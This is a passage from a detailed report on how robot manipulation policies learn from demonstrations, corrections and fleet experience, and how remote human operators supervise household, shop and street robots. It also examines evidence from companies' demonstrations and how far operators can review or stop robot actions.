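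$$A_\alpha=(1-\alpha)A+\alpha n ,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $n-A$. To produce a movement, the software starts with fresh noise at $\alpha=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until $\alpha=0$. In the example with the glass, noise that starts slightly left of centre ends up on the left-hand route, and noise on the other side ends up on the right. So the robot may take a different route the next time, even if nothing in the scene has changed.

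### One network instead of many stored actions

A policy cloned from demonstrations of one task can usually do only that task, whereas a vision-language-action model can do many because it takes a written instruction as one of its inputs. Engineers build such a model by taking a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, and training it further on robot demonstrations. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HELP* that some of these models output movements as tokens, the units in which language models write text, while others use diffusion or flow matching.

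Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.6}$ combines a 5-billion-parameter vision-language model with an "action expert", the part of the network that produces movements. The company later adapted it into $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report that the adapted model was initially trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot.

In Liu and colleagues' kitchen, the software responded to a request to open the oven by fetching a stored sequence with a matching name. A vision-language-action model has no stored sequences to look up by name. It uses the same parameters for "open the oven" and "open the microwave", so practice with one door can improve the robot's handling of the other. HomeBody, the humanoid system described earlier, uses named skills and no vision-language-action model.

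Sharing parameters may even let a skill transfer from one robot body to another. According to a blog post from the vendor Claru, $\pi_{0.7}$, a successor model from 2026, learned pouring mostly on one-armed robots and transferred the skill to two-armed ones in about 60 per cent of attempts. This figure is second-hand and only a rough indication.

### Turning a takeover into training data

DAgger's expert has to label every state the policy reaches. This is impractical with a robot arm, because few people can look at a picture and say how fast each joint should turn. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it needs correcting. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used this method on a fleet of two-armed robots in the following steps:

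1. The robot carries out the task with the current policy while an operator watches.
2. If the robot needs correcting, the operator takes over, steers it out of trouble and can then hand control back.
3. The software marks each moment of the recording to show whether the person or the policy was in control.
4. If the run succeeds, the software stores it and selects stretches of human control for training.
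5. The policy trains on those stretches, and the robots receive the new version while they continue working.

The policy learns in chunks of about 30 movements, or one second. Step 4 selects a chunk only if the person controlled every movement in it, so a half-second correction adds no training data, however well timed. The software also skips the first few possible starting points after each takeover, because people often hesitate or jerk the controls then. For example, if the operator steers for 4 seconds in the middle of a run, those 120 movements contain 91 complete chunks. If the software skips the first 10, it has 81 left to train on.

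During training, a further filter leaves out the examples in each batch that the policy predicts worst. In the batches the team inspected, about 5 to 10 per cent of examples had unusually large prediction errors. The team acknowledges that a large error doesn't prove the person's action was wrong. The filter may therefore discard some of the unusual rescues that the policy most needs to learn.

Adding corrections raised average success on five tabletop tasks from 36.3 per cent with demonstrations alone to 81.0 per cent. But on the three harder tasks, training with a single robot could make the policy worse, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

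### Calling a person only when needed

Human-gated DAgger normally requires someone to watch each robot all the time. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ARMADA, a system that monitors the robots and calls a person when something seems to be going wrong.

The policy's network condenses each camera picture into a list of numbers. The system's failure detector compares the lists from the current run with those from every demonstration using optimal transport, a method that pairs the lists so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The total difference from the closest demonstration is the warning index. If the index exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful runs, the robot joins a queue and the system assigns it to the next free operator.

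The operator cannot correct some failures once they have happened. For example, after the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, it can no longer pour them into the bowl. The system therefore finds the last moment when the warning index was at most a fifth of its current value. The robot returns to its pose at that moment, a person restores the scene, and the operator starts the correction from there.

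The team tested ARMADA on four tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds, retraining the policy between rounds. The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method that needs constant human supervision. ARMADA's success rate also rose more than four times as much as Sirius's.

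The fall in ARMADA's interventions overstates its improvement, because rewinding made it need more human intervention than Sirius in the first round. Every rewind may also require someone to put objects back. But policies trained without rewinding improved much less, so the extra work seems worthwhile.

Yu and colleagues report that the detector's balanced accuracy averages nearly 95 per cent. In a separate comparison, it scored 94.5 per cent on pouring marbles but only 80.2 per cent on hanging up the mug. If the policy failed in 50 of 100 attempts to hang up the mug, the detector would, at the measured rates, catch 39 of the failures, miss 11 and raise 9 false alarms during the successful attempts. An operator who relied only on alarms would learn of the 11 missed failures late or not at all.

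The detector reacts to a deviation after it has begun, so it can be slow to notice a subtle early mistake. It can also mistake a long but successful attempt for a failure. Some failures persisted after retraining because the policy misjudged the mug's orientation or how deeply the gripper held it. Corrections show the policy what to do in a situation, but they are of limited use if it can't recognise that situation from the image.

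### Two people and twelve robots

Zhai and colleagues still had people watch the robots, but divided the work so that two people could supervise twelve robots. The floor operator walked among the robots with a small Bluetooth keyboard, stopped any that were about to fail, and reset the scenes, deliberately arranging objects in ways that often caused the policy to fail. The teleoperator stayed in one place with a headset and took over the robots that needed help. Training a skilled teleoperator can take weeks or months, so this division reserved the teleoperator's time for steering.

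The robots' own attempts can also supply training data. A robot might miss a test tube twice, pick it up on the third try and finish the task. A policy trained on the whole recording would learn the two misses as well. A separately trained model, VLAC-CUT, therefore divides each recording into progress, idling, movements that cause failure, and recovery. The policy trains on the progress and recovery segments, together with the teleoperator's corrections.

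To measure the benefit, they trained two versions of each policy from the same starting point with the same number of human corrections. Only one version also used the selected stretches. The table shows the success rate after the last round, with successful tasks per hour in brackets.

| Task | Before | Corrections only | With selected stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% (10) | 60% (33) | 80% (42) |
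| Load a microplate reader | 30% (13) | 60% (25) | 90% (42) |
| Move four test tubes | 35% (14) | 70% (28) | 95% (37) |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and move it to a stirrer | 55% (66) | 70% (83) | 90% (112) |

The first three tasks took two rounds, and both final versions started from the better policy from the first round. The average time for the refrigerator task rose from 72 to 85 seconds after the first round, because the policy had learned to recover from mistakes and spent time doing so. It fell to 67 seconds after the second, because the policy made fewer mistakes.

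The gains appear in every task, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, although each success rate may rest on only 20 attempts, since all the rates are multiples of 5 per cent. VLAC-CUT makes many errors. On held-out recordings, it correctly judged whether the task had succeeded 84 per cent of the time. The experiment also didn't compare two people running twelve robots with other ways of staffing them, so it is better evidence for the selection of data than for the division of labour. People still did much of the teaching. For the refrigerator task, they supplied 94 initial demonstrations, then 201 corrections in the first round and 242 in the second.

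### Learning from how a run ends

The value of a correction depends on when the person intervenes, because the trouble they see may have started much earlier. Physical Intelligence's post describes a robot struggling to insert a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. An operator who takes over at the machine would teach the robot to insert a badly held portafilter rather than to pick it up correctly.

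The company's method, Recap, uses corrections but also learns from how each run ends. People label each run as a success or failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete, written as a negative number. The advantage of an action compares the situation before it with the situation $N$ steps later:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1}r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

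Here $V$ is the estimated value, and the reward $r_i$ is −1 for each ordinary step. Suppose the value function estimates 200 remaining steps before the robot picks up the portafilter. Thirty steps later, after a good grasp, it estimates 165. The advantage is $-30-165+200=5$, so the robot is five steps ahead of the original estimate. After a bad grasp, the estimate might instead be 260 steps, and the advantage would be $-30-260+200=-90$. The method can therefore identify the bad grasp before the insertion has failed.

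Recap labels each action as good or bad according to its advantage and trains the policy on all of them, with the label as an extra input. During later runs, the software always sets the label to "good". This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without treating them as examples to copy.

Amin and colleagues report that Recap more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. The paper also reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making. The company's post describes drinks made from 5.30 a.m. to 11.30 p.m., an 18-hour span that may include breaks.

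These long runs are impressive, but Physical Intelligence chose them as highlights. The company also reports a success rate of over 90 per cent, but it does so in a passage about the stages of its tasks, so the figure may apply to each stage separately. If so, the robot could still fail to make a four-stage drink about a third of the time.

The 96-robot study included an outside test of Recap on the same five tabletop tasks. One round of Recap raised the policies' average success rate from 81.0 to about 86 per cent, but success at packing a phone into its box fell from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent. The test used an older base model and only one round of training, and the team was comparing Recap with a method of its own. The results show that Recap doesn't always improve performance, but they don't refute the company's results.

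### Ninety-six robots with no new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tests a method that also starts from the policies trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, an operator only labels each attempt as a success or failure and resets the scene, and nobody takes over the robots to teach them.

The policy copies only successful movements, and the failures determine which of these get the most training. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to 3 seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches in which the pictures and joint angles changed in a similar way. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second of movement on either side, and trains on them more often than on the rest. A chunk entirely within a match gains one point of priority, and a chunk half inside it gains half a point. Each search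 reduces existing points by 12 per cent, which roughly halves them after five or six searches.

Average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. Each final policy made 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. Only the phone-packing task used all 96 robots, and its success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Six people teleoperating the robots succeeded in about 81 per cent of their attempts, so the policies outperformed the kind of teleoperation they were first trained on, which behaviour cloning alone would be unlikely to achieve.

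Choosing the right successes to copy was essential. In a test with 16 robots, the policy started at 79.2 per cent on phone packing. It rose to 86.7 per cent with the search but fell to 64.2 per cent when it trained on all successes equally. With only eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool, possibly because the fleet had too few relevant successes to copy.

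During the 96-robot run, people still had to judge every attempt and put every phone, charger and cable back. The fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, so if judging and resetting take half a minute per attempt, they are continuous work for twelve people. The new method eliminates skilled steering from this stage of training, but the amount of resetting grows with the fleet. AgiBot, which makes the robots, took part in the study. All five tasks were tabletop jobs for which the robots had already been trained specifically.

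### What robots manage in unfamiliar homes

Homes are much harder. Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, reported in September 2026 that its Helix 2.5 model had completed 56 per cent of whole household tasks in 30 homes that were new to it. It reported 9 per cent for a version without earlier training on human behaviour. If the two versions faced comparable tasks, that training made a large difference.

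These are the company's own figures. At a 56 per cent success rate, a robot given five such tasks would leave a little over two unfinished on average. If each task succeeded or failed independently, it would complete all five only about 6 per cent of the time. Performance can be far lower on tasks a model has not practised. The pretrained model in SAPS, for example, almost always failed without a person's help.

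Robots in commercial use still get help from human operators. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence praised $\pi_{0.6}$ for working faster, succeeding more often and causing "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

### No list of actions to inspect

A recording is usually the better choice for a factory job where clamps hold every part in place, because the robot makes the same movement every time and an engineer can check it in advance. A learned policy is more useful in a kitchen, despite its failures, because mugs, chairs and cupboard doors are rarely in the same position from one day to the next, and the policy can adjust to such changes.

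With a learned policy, an operator can no longer look up what the robot can do. An action library might contain "open oven" but not "open window". A vision-language-action model accepts both instructions, but nobody can tell from its billions of parameters whether it can carry them out. Testing gives some idea, but only for homes and objects similar to those in the test.

A learned policy has no explicit preconditions unless engineers add a separate check. If every demonstration of placing a mug began with the mug in the gripper, the policy may perform the placing motion even when the gripper is empty.

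Some parts of these systems produce output that a person can read. For long jobs such as making espresso, $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ uses a higher-level policy that works in language, so a supervisor could check the planned steps if the interface displayed them. Recap's value function estimates progress, and ARMADA's detector produces a warning index. All three can help someone decide when to step in, but none shows the path the arm is about to take.

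Repairs to a policy are also harder to confine to one task. An engineer can replace a faulty recording and then test the tasks that use it. A policy uses the same parameters for every task, and Zhai and colleagues note that training it only on new data often makes it worse elsewhere. One of their remedies mixes in all the old data. Another reduces the influence of examples that the policy predicts badly, which protects old skills but slows the learning of new recoveries. With either remedy, a correction for the refrigerator door could still change how the robot handles a test tube, so engineers have to test both.

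In a fleet that learns while it works, the policy may also change during a supervisor's shift. In the phone-packing tests with 16 robots, the best setting was to send out a new version after every 500 training updates, and robots doing the same task could run different versions at the same time. A supervisor who has learned where one robot tends to fail can't assume that the robot beside it will fail in the same place, or that either robot's weak points will stay the same later in the shift.

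## Remote operators of robots in homes, shops and streets

Very few humanoid robots work in homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* cites a Barclays estimate that companies deployed about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 per cent of them in industrial settings such as factories and warehouses. The household robots that customers can hire or order still rely on people, many of them in another building, for work the robots can't yet do reliably alone.

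### Hiring a robot for an hour

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, began offering cleaning by humanoid robots at the end of July 2026. It selected its first customers from applicants and charged $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A second robot cost another $30. By November the price was $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's summary of a reporter's test, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Human cleaners in the city charge about $85 an hour on average, according to figures from the consumer site Angi cited in Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. The robot is slower than a person, so it may not clean a home for less money despite its lower hourly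 rate.

The robot is an adapted Unitree G1, the same model as in HomeBody. It is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms, and wears rubber soles and pilates socks to stop it slipping. Tau gives it 3D-printed claws for hands and a 3D-printed head with antennae that connect it to the company's headquarters.

The fees cover very little of the cost. CBS News reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports that the fleet of eight robots had worked for about 160 hours over almost 100 cleanings. At $30 an hour, they would have earned $4,800, less than a tenth of the cost of one robot, and Tau also has to pay the operators. TecnoAndroid describes the service as free, which conflicts with the other reports. For now, the recordings are probably worth more to Tau than the fees, because it uses them to train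 its models.

### Which parts the robot does alone

Accounts of the operator's role vary. At the launch, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said current AI couldn't fully control a humanoid, so a person operated it from a central location with help from AI. In September, Min (2026) wrote in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* that the robots were not autonomous and that a trained operator controlled each one. CBS News describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. By November, Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help.

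Some of the disagreement disappears if the statements refer to different control loops. Koch told CBS News that the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that humans mostly directed it. A robot can push a vacuum cleaner and keep its balance while a person chooses the next patch of floor. The movement is then autonomous, but the job is under supervisory control. Newsit reported that early in its training the robot missed places behind or under tables and chairs, so the choice of patch matters. By November the robot may have learned to choose for itself, or Weinzierl may have been talking only about the movement.

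The reports from September to November suggest roughly this division of work:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Vacuuming, mopping, wiping surfaces | Robot, perhaps with a person choosing where |
| Loading the dishwasher, cleaning the toilet, scrubbing the bath | Robot with a remote operator's help |
| Making beds, folding laundry | Operator performs the movements and the robot copies them |

Newsroom America calls the method in the last row "kinematic guidance". It is a form of teleoperation, in which sensors record the operator's movements and transmit them to the robot. The operator wears virtual-reality goggles that show the robot's camera view. According to menow.fr's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*, a supervisor can also let the robot do a task autonomously and then take back control.

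Even a skilled operator can't make up for the limits of the robot's hands. Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet* describes an October test of two of Tau's robots by a reporter from the financial news site MarketWatch. The robots, which have claws for hands, did fairly well at vacuuming, dusting and mopping but had trouble with jobs that need precise finger movements, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher.

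None of this gives a figure for how much of a cleaning the robot does alone. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that an early television report on the service included no measures of autonomy. A robot that works with a remote operator could vacuum by itself for 50 minutes of an hour, or for only ten.

### Two visits and a chest

The MIT Technology Review reporter booked a cleaning without at first disclosing their profession, which makes the test more informative than a company demonstration. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl said it stalled because heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another.

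If her explanation is right, a fault at the operator's end stopped a robot that was itself working properly. A remotely operated robot needs working equipment in two places and a connection between them. Local autonomy can reduce this dependence, but only for jobs that the robot can finish without help. Koch had told CBS News that the robot couldn't walk upstairs by itself, so it could not continue when it lost its operator at the front steps.

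The second visit went more smoothly, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. An operator could miss either mistake, because the head and wrist cameras may not show an elbow brushing a bottle off a shelf, and a dripping tap is easier to hear than to see.

In another reported case, the robot went on cleaning a chest that a customer had told it to avoid, because the operator hadn't heard the instruction. The operator could have moved the arm away but didn't know that there was any reason to. According to Min, Tau's privacy policy says that the robots' microphones are disabled and that the company records no audio. If the microphones were off during that visit, the operator couldn't have heard anything said to the robot through them. A customer could easily assume otherwise, because the robot has a head and a name.

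Tau's terms let customers name forbidden areas before the visit, which can prevent some of these problems. Anyone present can also ask for the session to stop, according to menow.fr. The company usually drops off the robots with a supervisor, and a supervisor who stays within earshot could pass on a request that the robot's microphones miss.

Other early customers were happier. One woman, who hired a robot in August, said it was slower than a human cleaner but she didn't have to redo any of its work. Another customer found it fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface but less effective on the bathtub. These people had volunteered for an experiment, and some were mainly curious, so they were probably more forgiving than someone who needs a clean bathroom every week.

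Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids can also injure people. They are heavier than they look, can fall over, and can hit someone while thrashing about to get up. Their grippers can pinch a person who tries to lift them. Koch said that technicians watch for people who come too close and can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. This protects a child only if the technician notices the child in time, and the robot takes some time to lie down.

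### Letting an operator see the home

A remote operator has to see the room the robot is working in. Tau's robots record continuous video from cameras on the head and wrists, and they collect depth data on the room's layout. Min reports that Tau keeps the recordings indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete them. Tau says it doesn't sell customers' personal information or use the footage for behavioural advertising.

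Deleting the recordings prevents their future use but can't undo their effect on a model that has already trained on them, according to menow.fr. TecnoAndroid reports that customers can't switch the cameras off during a session and that the footage may include people's unblurred faces. A camera used for tidying a desk will also record the papers on it, such as the receipts and bills Goldberg mentions.

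Tau keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer includes those rooms when booking. This default is sensible, but it excludes the rooms where people might most want help. Weinzierl told Reuters that Tau had looked for jobs nobody wants to do, such as cleaning the toilet and making the bed. Customers who want either job done have to let the robot's cameras into a private room.

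1X, a Norwegian-American company, asks owners to make a similar choice about NEO, a humanoid it sells to households for $20,000. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) gives its height as 168 centimetres and its weight as 30 kilograms. A built-in AI system handles basic tasks. For difficult ones, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset takes over, sees what the robot sees, and makes a recording that the robot can later learn from.

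Under the arrangement 1X described when it opened orders in October 2025, the owner schedules these sessions and must agree before an operator connects. A light on the robot shows when a person is in control. The software can blur people in the operator's view, and the owner can mark areas where the robot must not go. The light is useful to guests and children, who haven't agreed to the session and might otherwise assume they were alone with a machine. But it doesn't show who the operator is or what they can see, and blurring people doesn't hide documents such as bank statements.

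Both companies also ask customers to trust the operator to follow the rules. Owners can see whether a human cleaner is reading their post, but when they watch a robot they can see only where its head points, not whether the remote operator is looking at letters in the corner of the camera image.

### How much NEO did by itself

In an early test by a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). Dobré noviny's *Naloží umývačku riadu a poskladá bielizeň* reports that the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was steering it, so better software alone might not make it much faster. Some of the delay comes from the hardware, the controls and the caution needed when moving someone else's dishes.

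*How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*, in The New York Times, describes a visit during which NEO walked through the dining room and kitchen by itself, while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands with a headset and two joysticks. An observer could easily have concluded that the robot was doing everything on its own.

Walking is also the skill that transfers best from one home to another. A controller can keep a robot upright with little information about what is in a kitchen, but it needs those details to open an unfamiliar dishwasher and find space for a bowl.

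### A robot, an engineer and a cleaner

In Shenzhen, the company X Square Robot sends a human cleaner along with its robot. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan (about 28 Singapore dollars). The robot, Quanta X1 Pro, has two arms on a wheeled base and works mostly autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*. An engineer also came to watch the robot throughout.

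The robot straightened two chairs, put two pairs of shoes on a rack and folded four pieces of laundry. The trousers and a cardigan took nearly nine minutes each, and blouses took half as long. If the other two pieces were blouses, the folding took about 27 minutes. The reporter also asked the robot to wipe the table, which wasn't one of its usual tasks. It did, but it ignored the bottle of detergent and left breadcrumbs behind. When it tried to remove a full rubbish bag, the bag got stuck and the engineer finished the job.

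Meanwhile the cleaner, Aunty Tan, washed the dishes, cleaned the kitchen, scrubbed the toilet, mopped the floor, folded the rest of the laundry and wiped every surface that the robot hadn't. "Look at the robot, what did it really do?" she asked.

Tau and X Square both use people to do what their robots cannot do alone. Tau's operators work through the robot, so one machine appears to clean the whole flat. X Square's robot does the few things it can manage, and a person does the rest by hand. X Square's customers get a cleaner home than Tau's and can see exactly who did what. Tau's method produces more demonstrations of difficult tasks, because every bed that an operator makes through the robot is recorded.

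iDNES.cz's *Roboti se trénují na domácí práce* quotes X Square's chief executive, Wang Qian, as saying that the robot sometimes puts slippers in the kitchen or stops halfway through wiping a table "to think". He said that an employee steps in remotely whenever the robot fails or doesn't finish a task. Errors like the misplaced slippers are hard for such a system to handle, because the robot may report success and never request help.

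### Help on request in shops and on streets

Outside the home, two companies have robots that call a person only when they need help, but each company's operators handle these requests differently.

Telexistence, a Japanese company, makes robots that restock drinks in convenience stores. The robot normally picks up each bottle or can and puts it on the shelf by itself. If it drops one or can't place it, a remote operator takes over the arm by teleoperation, corrects the problem and hands back control.

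When a Waymo driverless taxi encounters something its software can't interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car's software still controls the steering and brakes, so this is closer to supervisory control than to direct teleoperation.

Signal delay helps explain the difference. A shelf robot can hold still while an operator puts on a headset, and half a second of latency may require no more than a second attempt at grasping a bottle. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second, so steering it remotely in traffic would be dangerous, but an operator's answer such as "the left lane is open" is still useful if it arrives a little late.

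The fan-out formula described earlier shows why both arrangements can be economical. Suppose a shelf robot handles one bottle every 30 seconds and needs help with one in 25. It then works for 750 seconds between rescues. If each rescue takes a minute, one operator could in theory look after

$$FO=\frac{750+60}{60}=13.5$$

robots, compared with one robot per operator at Tau. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the robot recognising its own failures. If it doesn't notice that a bottle has fallen, someone has to watch it continuously, and the advantage disappears.

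In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote assistants at about the same time. There were enough assistants for an ordinary evening, but too few to handle the surge, and some cars stood in the road while they waited. Such a backlog is more dangerous on the street than in a shop, because stationary cars can block an ambulance, while delayed shop robots would leave shelves empty for a while.

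### The operators' work

Koch hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning used two robots for an hour, with one operator per robot, Tau would need 2,000 operator-hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. If one person could manage four robots at once, about 13 people would be enough.

The job combines skilled movement with watching. To make a bed through a robot, the operator wears goggles, performs the motions and judges the pull of the sheet mostly by eye. While the robot vacuums, the same person may only have to check that it doesn't miss a corner or approach a pet. As the robot improves, operators will spend more of their time watching and will face the problems that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

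Weinzierl argues that cleaning has high turnover and a high risk of injury, and that few people want the job. Remote work removes some hazards, such as kneeling on a wet floor or breathing in cleaning products. But long sessions in a headset can cause strain, and the operator still has to make the arm movements. The job may also be temporary by design, since every corrected movement can help train a policy that needs fewer operators. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Goldberg thinks effective cleaning by robots is another decade away, and a Barclays analyst expects meaningful adoption to take at least five years.

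Koch's date looks optimistic. As recently as November, a person had to perform the motion for making beds, and Figure says its Helix 2.5 completed just over half of its tasks in new homes.

### Videos of robots at work

A viewer can't reliably tell from a video who is controlling a robot. At Tesla's event in October 2024, people remotely helped its Optimus robots as they mingled with guests, but nobody announced this on stage. A widely seen video from the same year showed Tesla's robot catching a tennis ball. Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers* explains that a technician was guiding it off screen. Both demonstrations provided some evidence about Tesla's hardware, because even a skilled operator can't catch a ball with a slow hand, but they were poor evidence of what its software could do.

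According to Goldberg, viewers of a recorded demonstration don't know whether someone has sped it up, whether a person is working behind the scenes, or whether the makers arranged the room so carefully that the robot succeeded that time. In a video from 29 October 2026, Tau showed the cleaning in one take at four times normal speed, then released a longer version at normal speed. Viewers can therefore see the actual speed and rule out cuts that hide a failure, but they can't tell how many takes came before or which movements came from an operator.

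Some makers now say when a robot is acting alone. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's humanoid cleans living room* reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company's robot was fully autonomous in a video of it tidying a living room. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes a competing robot, questioned the claim. An independent observer with access to the control logs could settle such a dispute, but the video can't, because a movement looks the same whether it comes from a policy or from a person in a headset.

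Even when the label "autonomous" is accurate, it usually means only that nobody steered the robot during the clip. The robot may have practised in the same room, or failed repeatedly before the recorded success. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may perform it unreliably in deployment. The Shenzhen visit was slow and clumsy, but it is better evidence than most polished videos because the reporter described the failures as well.

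### What counts as an intervention

Companies also choose which figures to publish, and they have no common definition of an intervention. In the Shenzhen flat, the engineer helped the robot over a raised threshold, twice fixed a loose wire, adjusted its internet connection and took out the rubbish bag. A company could accurately report five interventions if it counted every time he helped, one if it counted only tasks that a person had to finish, or none if it counted only remote takeovers.

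The unit used to measure a robot's need for help also matters. A shelf robot that handles one bottle every 30 seconds and needs help with only 4 per cent of them still needs help almost five times an hour. A cleaning robot could need help just once an hour, but for half an hour each time.

If an intervention is strictly defined as taking over from a robot that was acting autonomously, a less capable robot can look better. A cleaning teleoperated from start to finish would have an intervention rate of zero. The number of takeovers therefore means little without the share of working time that the robot spent in each mode. Neither figure shows how often an operator should have stepped in but didn't notice.

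## What an operator can check and stop at each layer

To stop a mistake, an operator has to notice it and act before it does harm. How much they can notice depends on the kind of command they gave.

| Command | Before the movement | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The operator's own intention | Video, and sometimes force | A record of commands and movements |
| Blended | The computer's guess at the goal, if the screen shows it | Whether the arm follows the hand | Both commands, if the software stored them |
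| Named action | Name, target, preconditions, perhaps a preview of the path | Progress and sensor readings | Whether the expected effects hold |
| Written plan or program | Every step and condition | The current step | Which steps ran and what they reported |
| Learned policy | The instruction and earlier test results | The movement, and perhaps a warning index | A recording, without the reason |

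When an operator commands the arm directly, nobody else can review the command before the arm moves, but software can reject a movement that is too fast or would leave a permitted area.

A blended command can be hard to interpret even afterwards. Suppose a log shows only that the arm moved right at 6 centimetres a second while the computer had 80 per cent of the control. The person and the computer may both have commanded exactly that. Or, as in the earlier example, the person may have tried to correct the robot by pushing left towards a bowl, and the computer overruled them. The software has to store both commands and the weight so that an operator can tell these cases apart.

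A live display of who is in control helps only if the operator looks at it. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, the computer sometimes took over one of two robot arms while the operator kept steering the other. The interface showed a pop-up message at each takeover, but participants were watching the task camera and overlooked it, which led to minor conflicts over control. The handle also moved when the computer took over, but this didn't prevent every conflict.

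With a named action, the operator can check the target before the robot moves. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, 16 participants collected rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. When they looked at a rock, the software highlighted it, and the arm moved only after they pressed a button. The software also enforced a precondition that they could select only rocks when the gripper was empty and only places to put a rock down when it was full.

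Operators took 18 seconds per rock when they approved each spot with a button press and 48 seconds with a joystick, although timing started at different points for the two methods. When each rock had to land in a 10-centimetre square, they placed 126 of 144 correctly with the button and 135 with the joystick. Joystick users could correct the position until they released the rock, whereas button users approved a spot before the arm moved towards it.

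Approving a recording has the same weakness, so *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) used single-click playback of a stored motion only as a benchmark for low mental effort in its test with 20 people.

### Plans that don't match the movement

A written plan is the easiest thing to review, but the robot can carry out a correct plan badly. An operator who reads "Put the mug on the shelf" can't tell from it that the robot's elbow will hit a glass on the way. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes this as a gap between the plan a robot model writes and the physical outcome of its movements.

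Software can compare a model's written reasoning with its actions while the robot works, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between them is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model might write "the mug is empty, so I will turn it upside down in the dishwasher", and then turn over a mug full of coffee. The action matches the reasoning, but the model wrongly identified the mug as empty. A reviewer therefore has to check the steps and also compare the stated facts with the camera picture.

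A learned policy that writes no plan leaves the operator with its test record. If a policy has opened a cupboard 100 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, because

$$0.97^{100}\approx0.05,$$

so a policy that bad would pass the test one time in 20. A fleet carrying out 1,000 such actions an hour would then fail 30 times an hour.

### Whether a library makes oversight easier

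A library of actions is useful because people can read it. A family could go through 30 actions, delete "turn on hob", and allow "pour" only over cups and the sink. Engineers can test each action separately, and the software can refuse to run anything else. Nobody can edit a vision-language-action model this way.

However, a sequence of harmless actions can be harmful, such as "pick up", "put in microwave" and "switch on microwave" when the object is a fork. With 20 actions and 30 objects, there are 600 possible commands and 216 million sequences of three. Most make no sense, but there are too many to test. A rule against heating metal would prevent this example, provided the robot recognises the fork as metal and keeps track of it being in the microwave.

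The right action can also have the wrong target. If the camera software mistakes a laptop for a tray, "place glass on tray" still passes every check on the action's name and preconditions.

A single general action can also undo the restrictions. If the library contains "move the gripper to any position", a language model can use it to push a pan off the hob, even though the library has no "push pan" action. Removing actions can also make a robot less safe, because a robot that can't touch the hob can't turn it off in an emergency.

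An action library is still useful for oversight because a short list of actions with restricted targets rules out many accidents in advance. It works best as a limit on what the robot may attempt. It gives little assurance that a permitted movement will go well, so a person or an automatic system also has to be able to stop the arm.

### How far the hand travels before it stops

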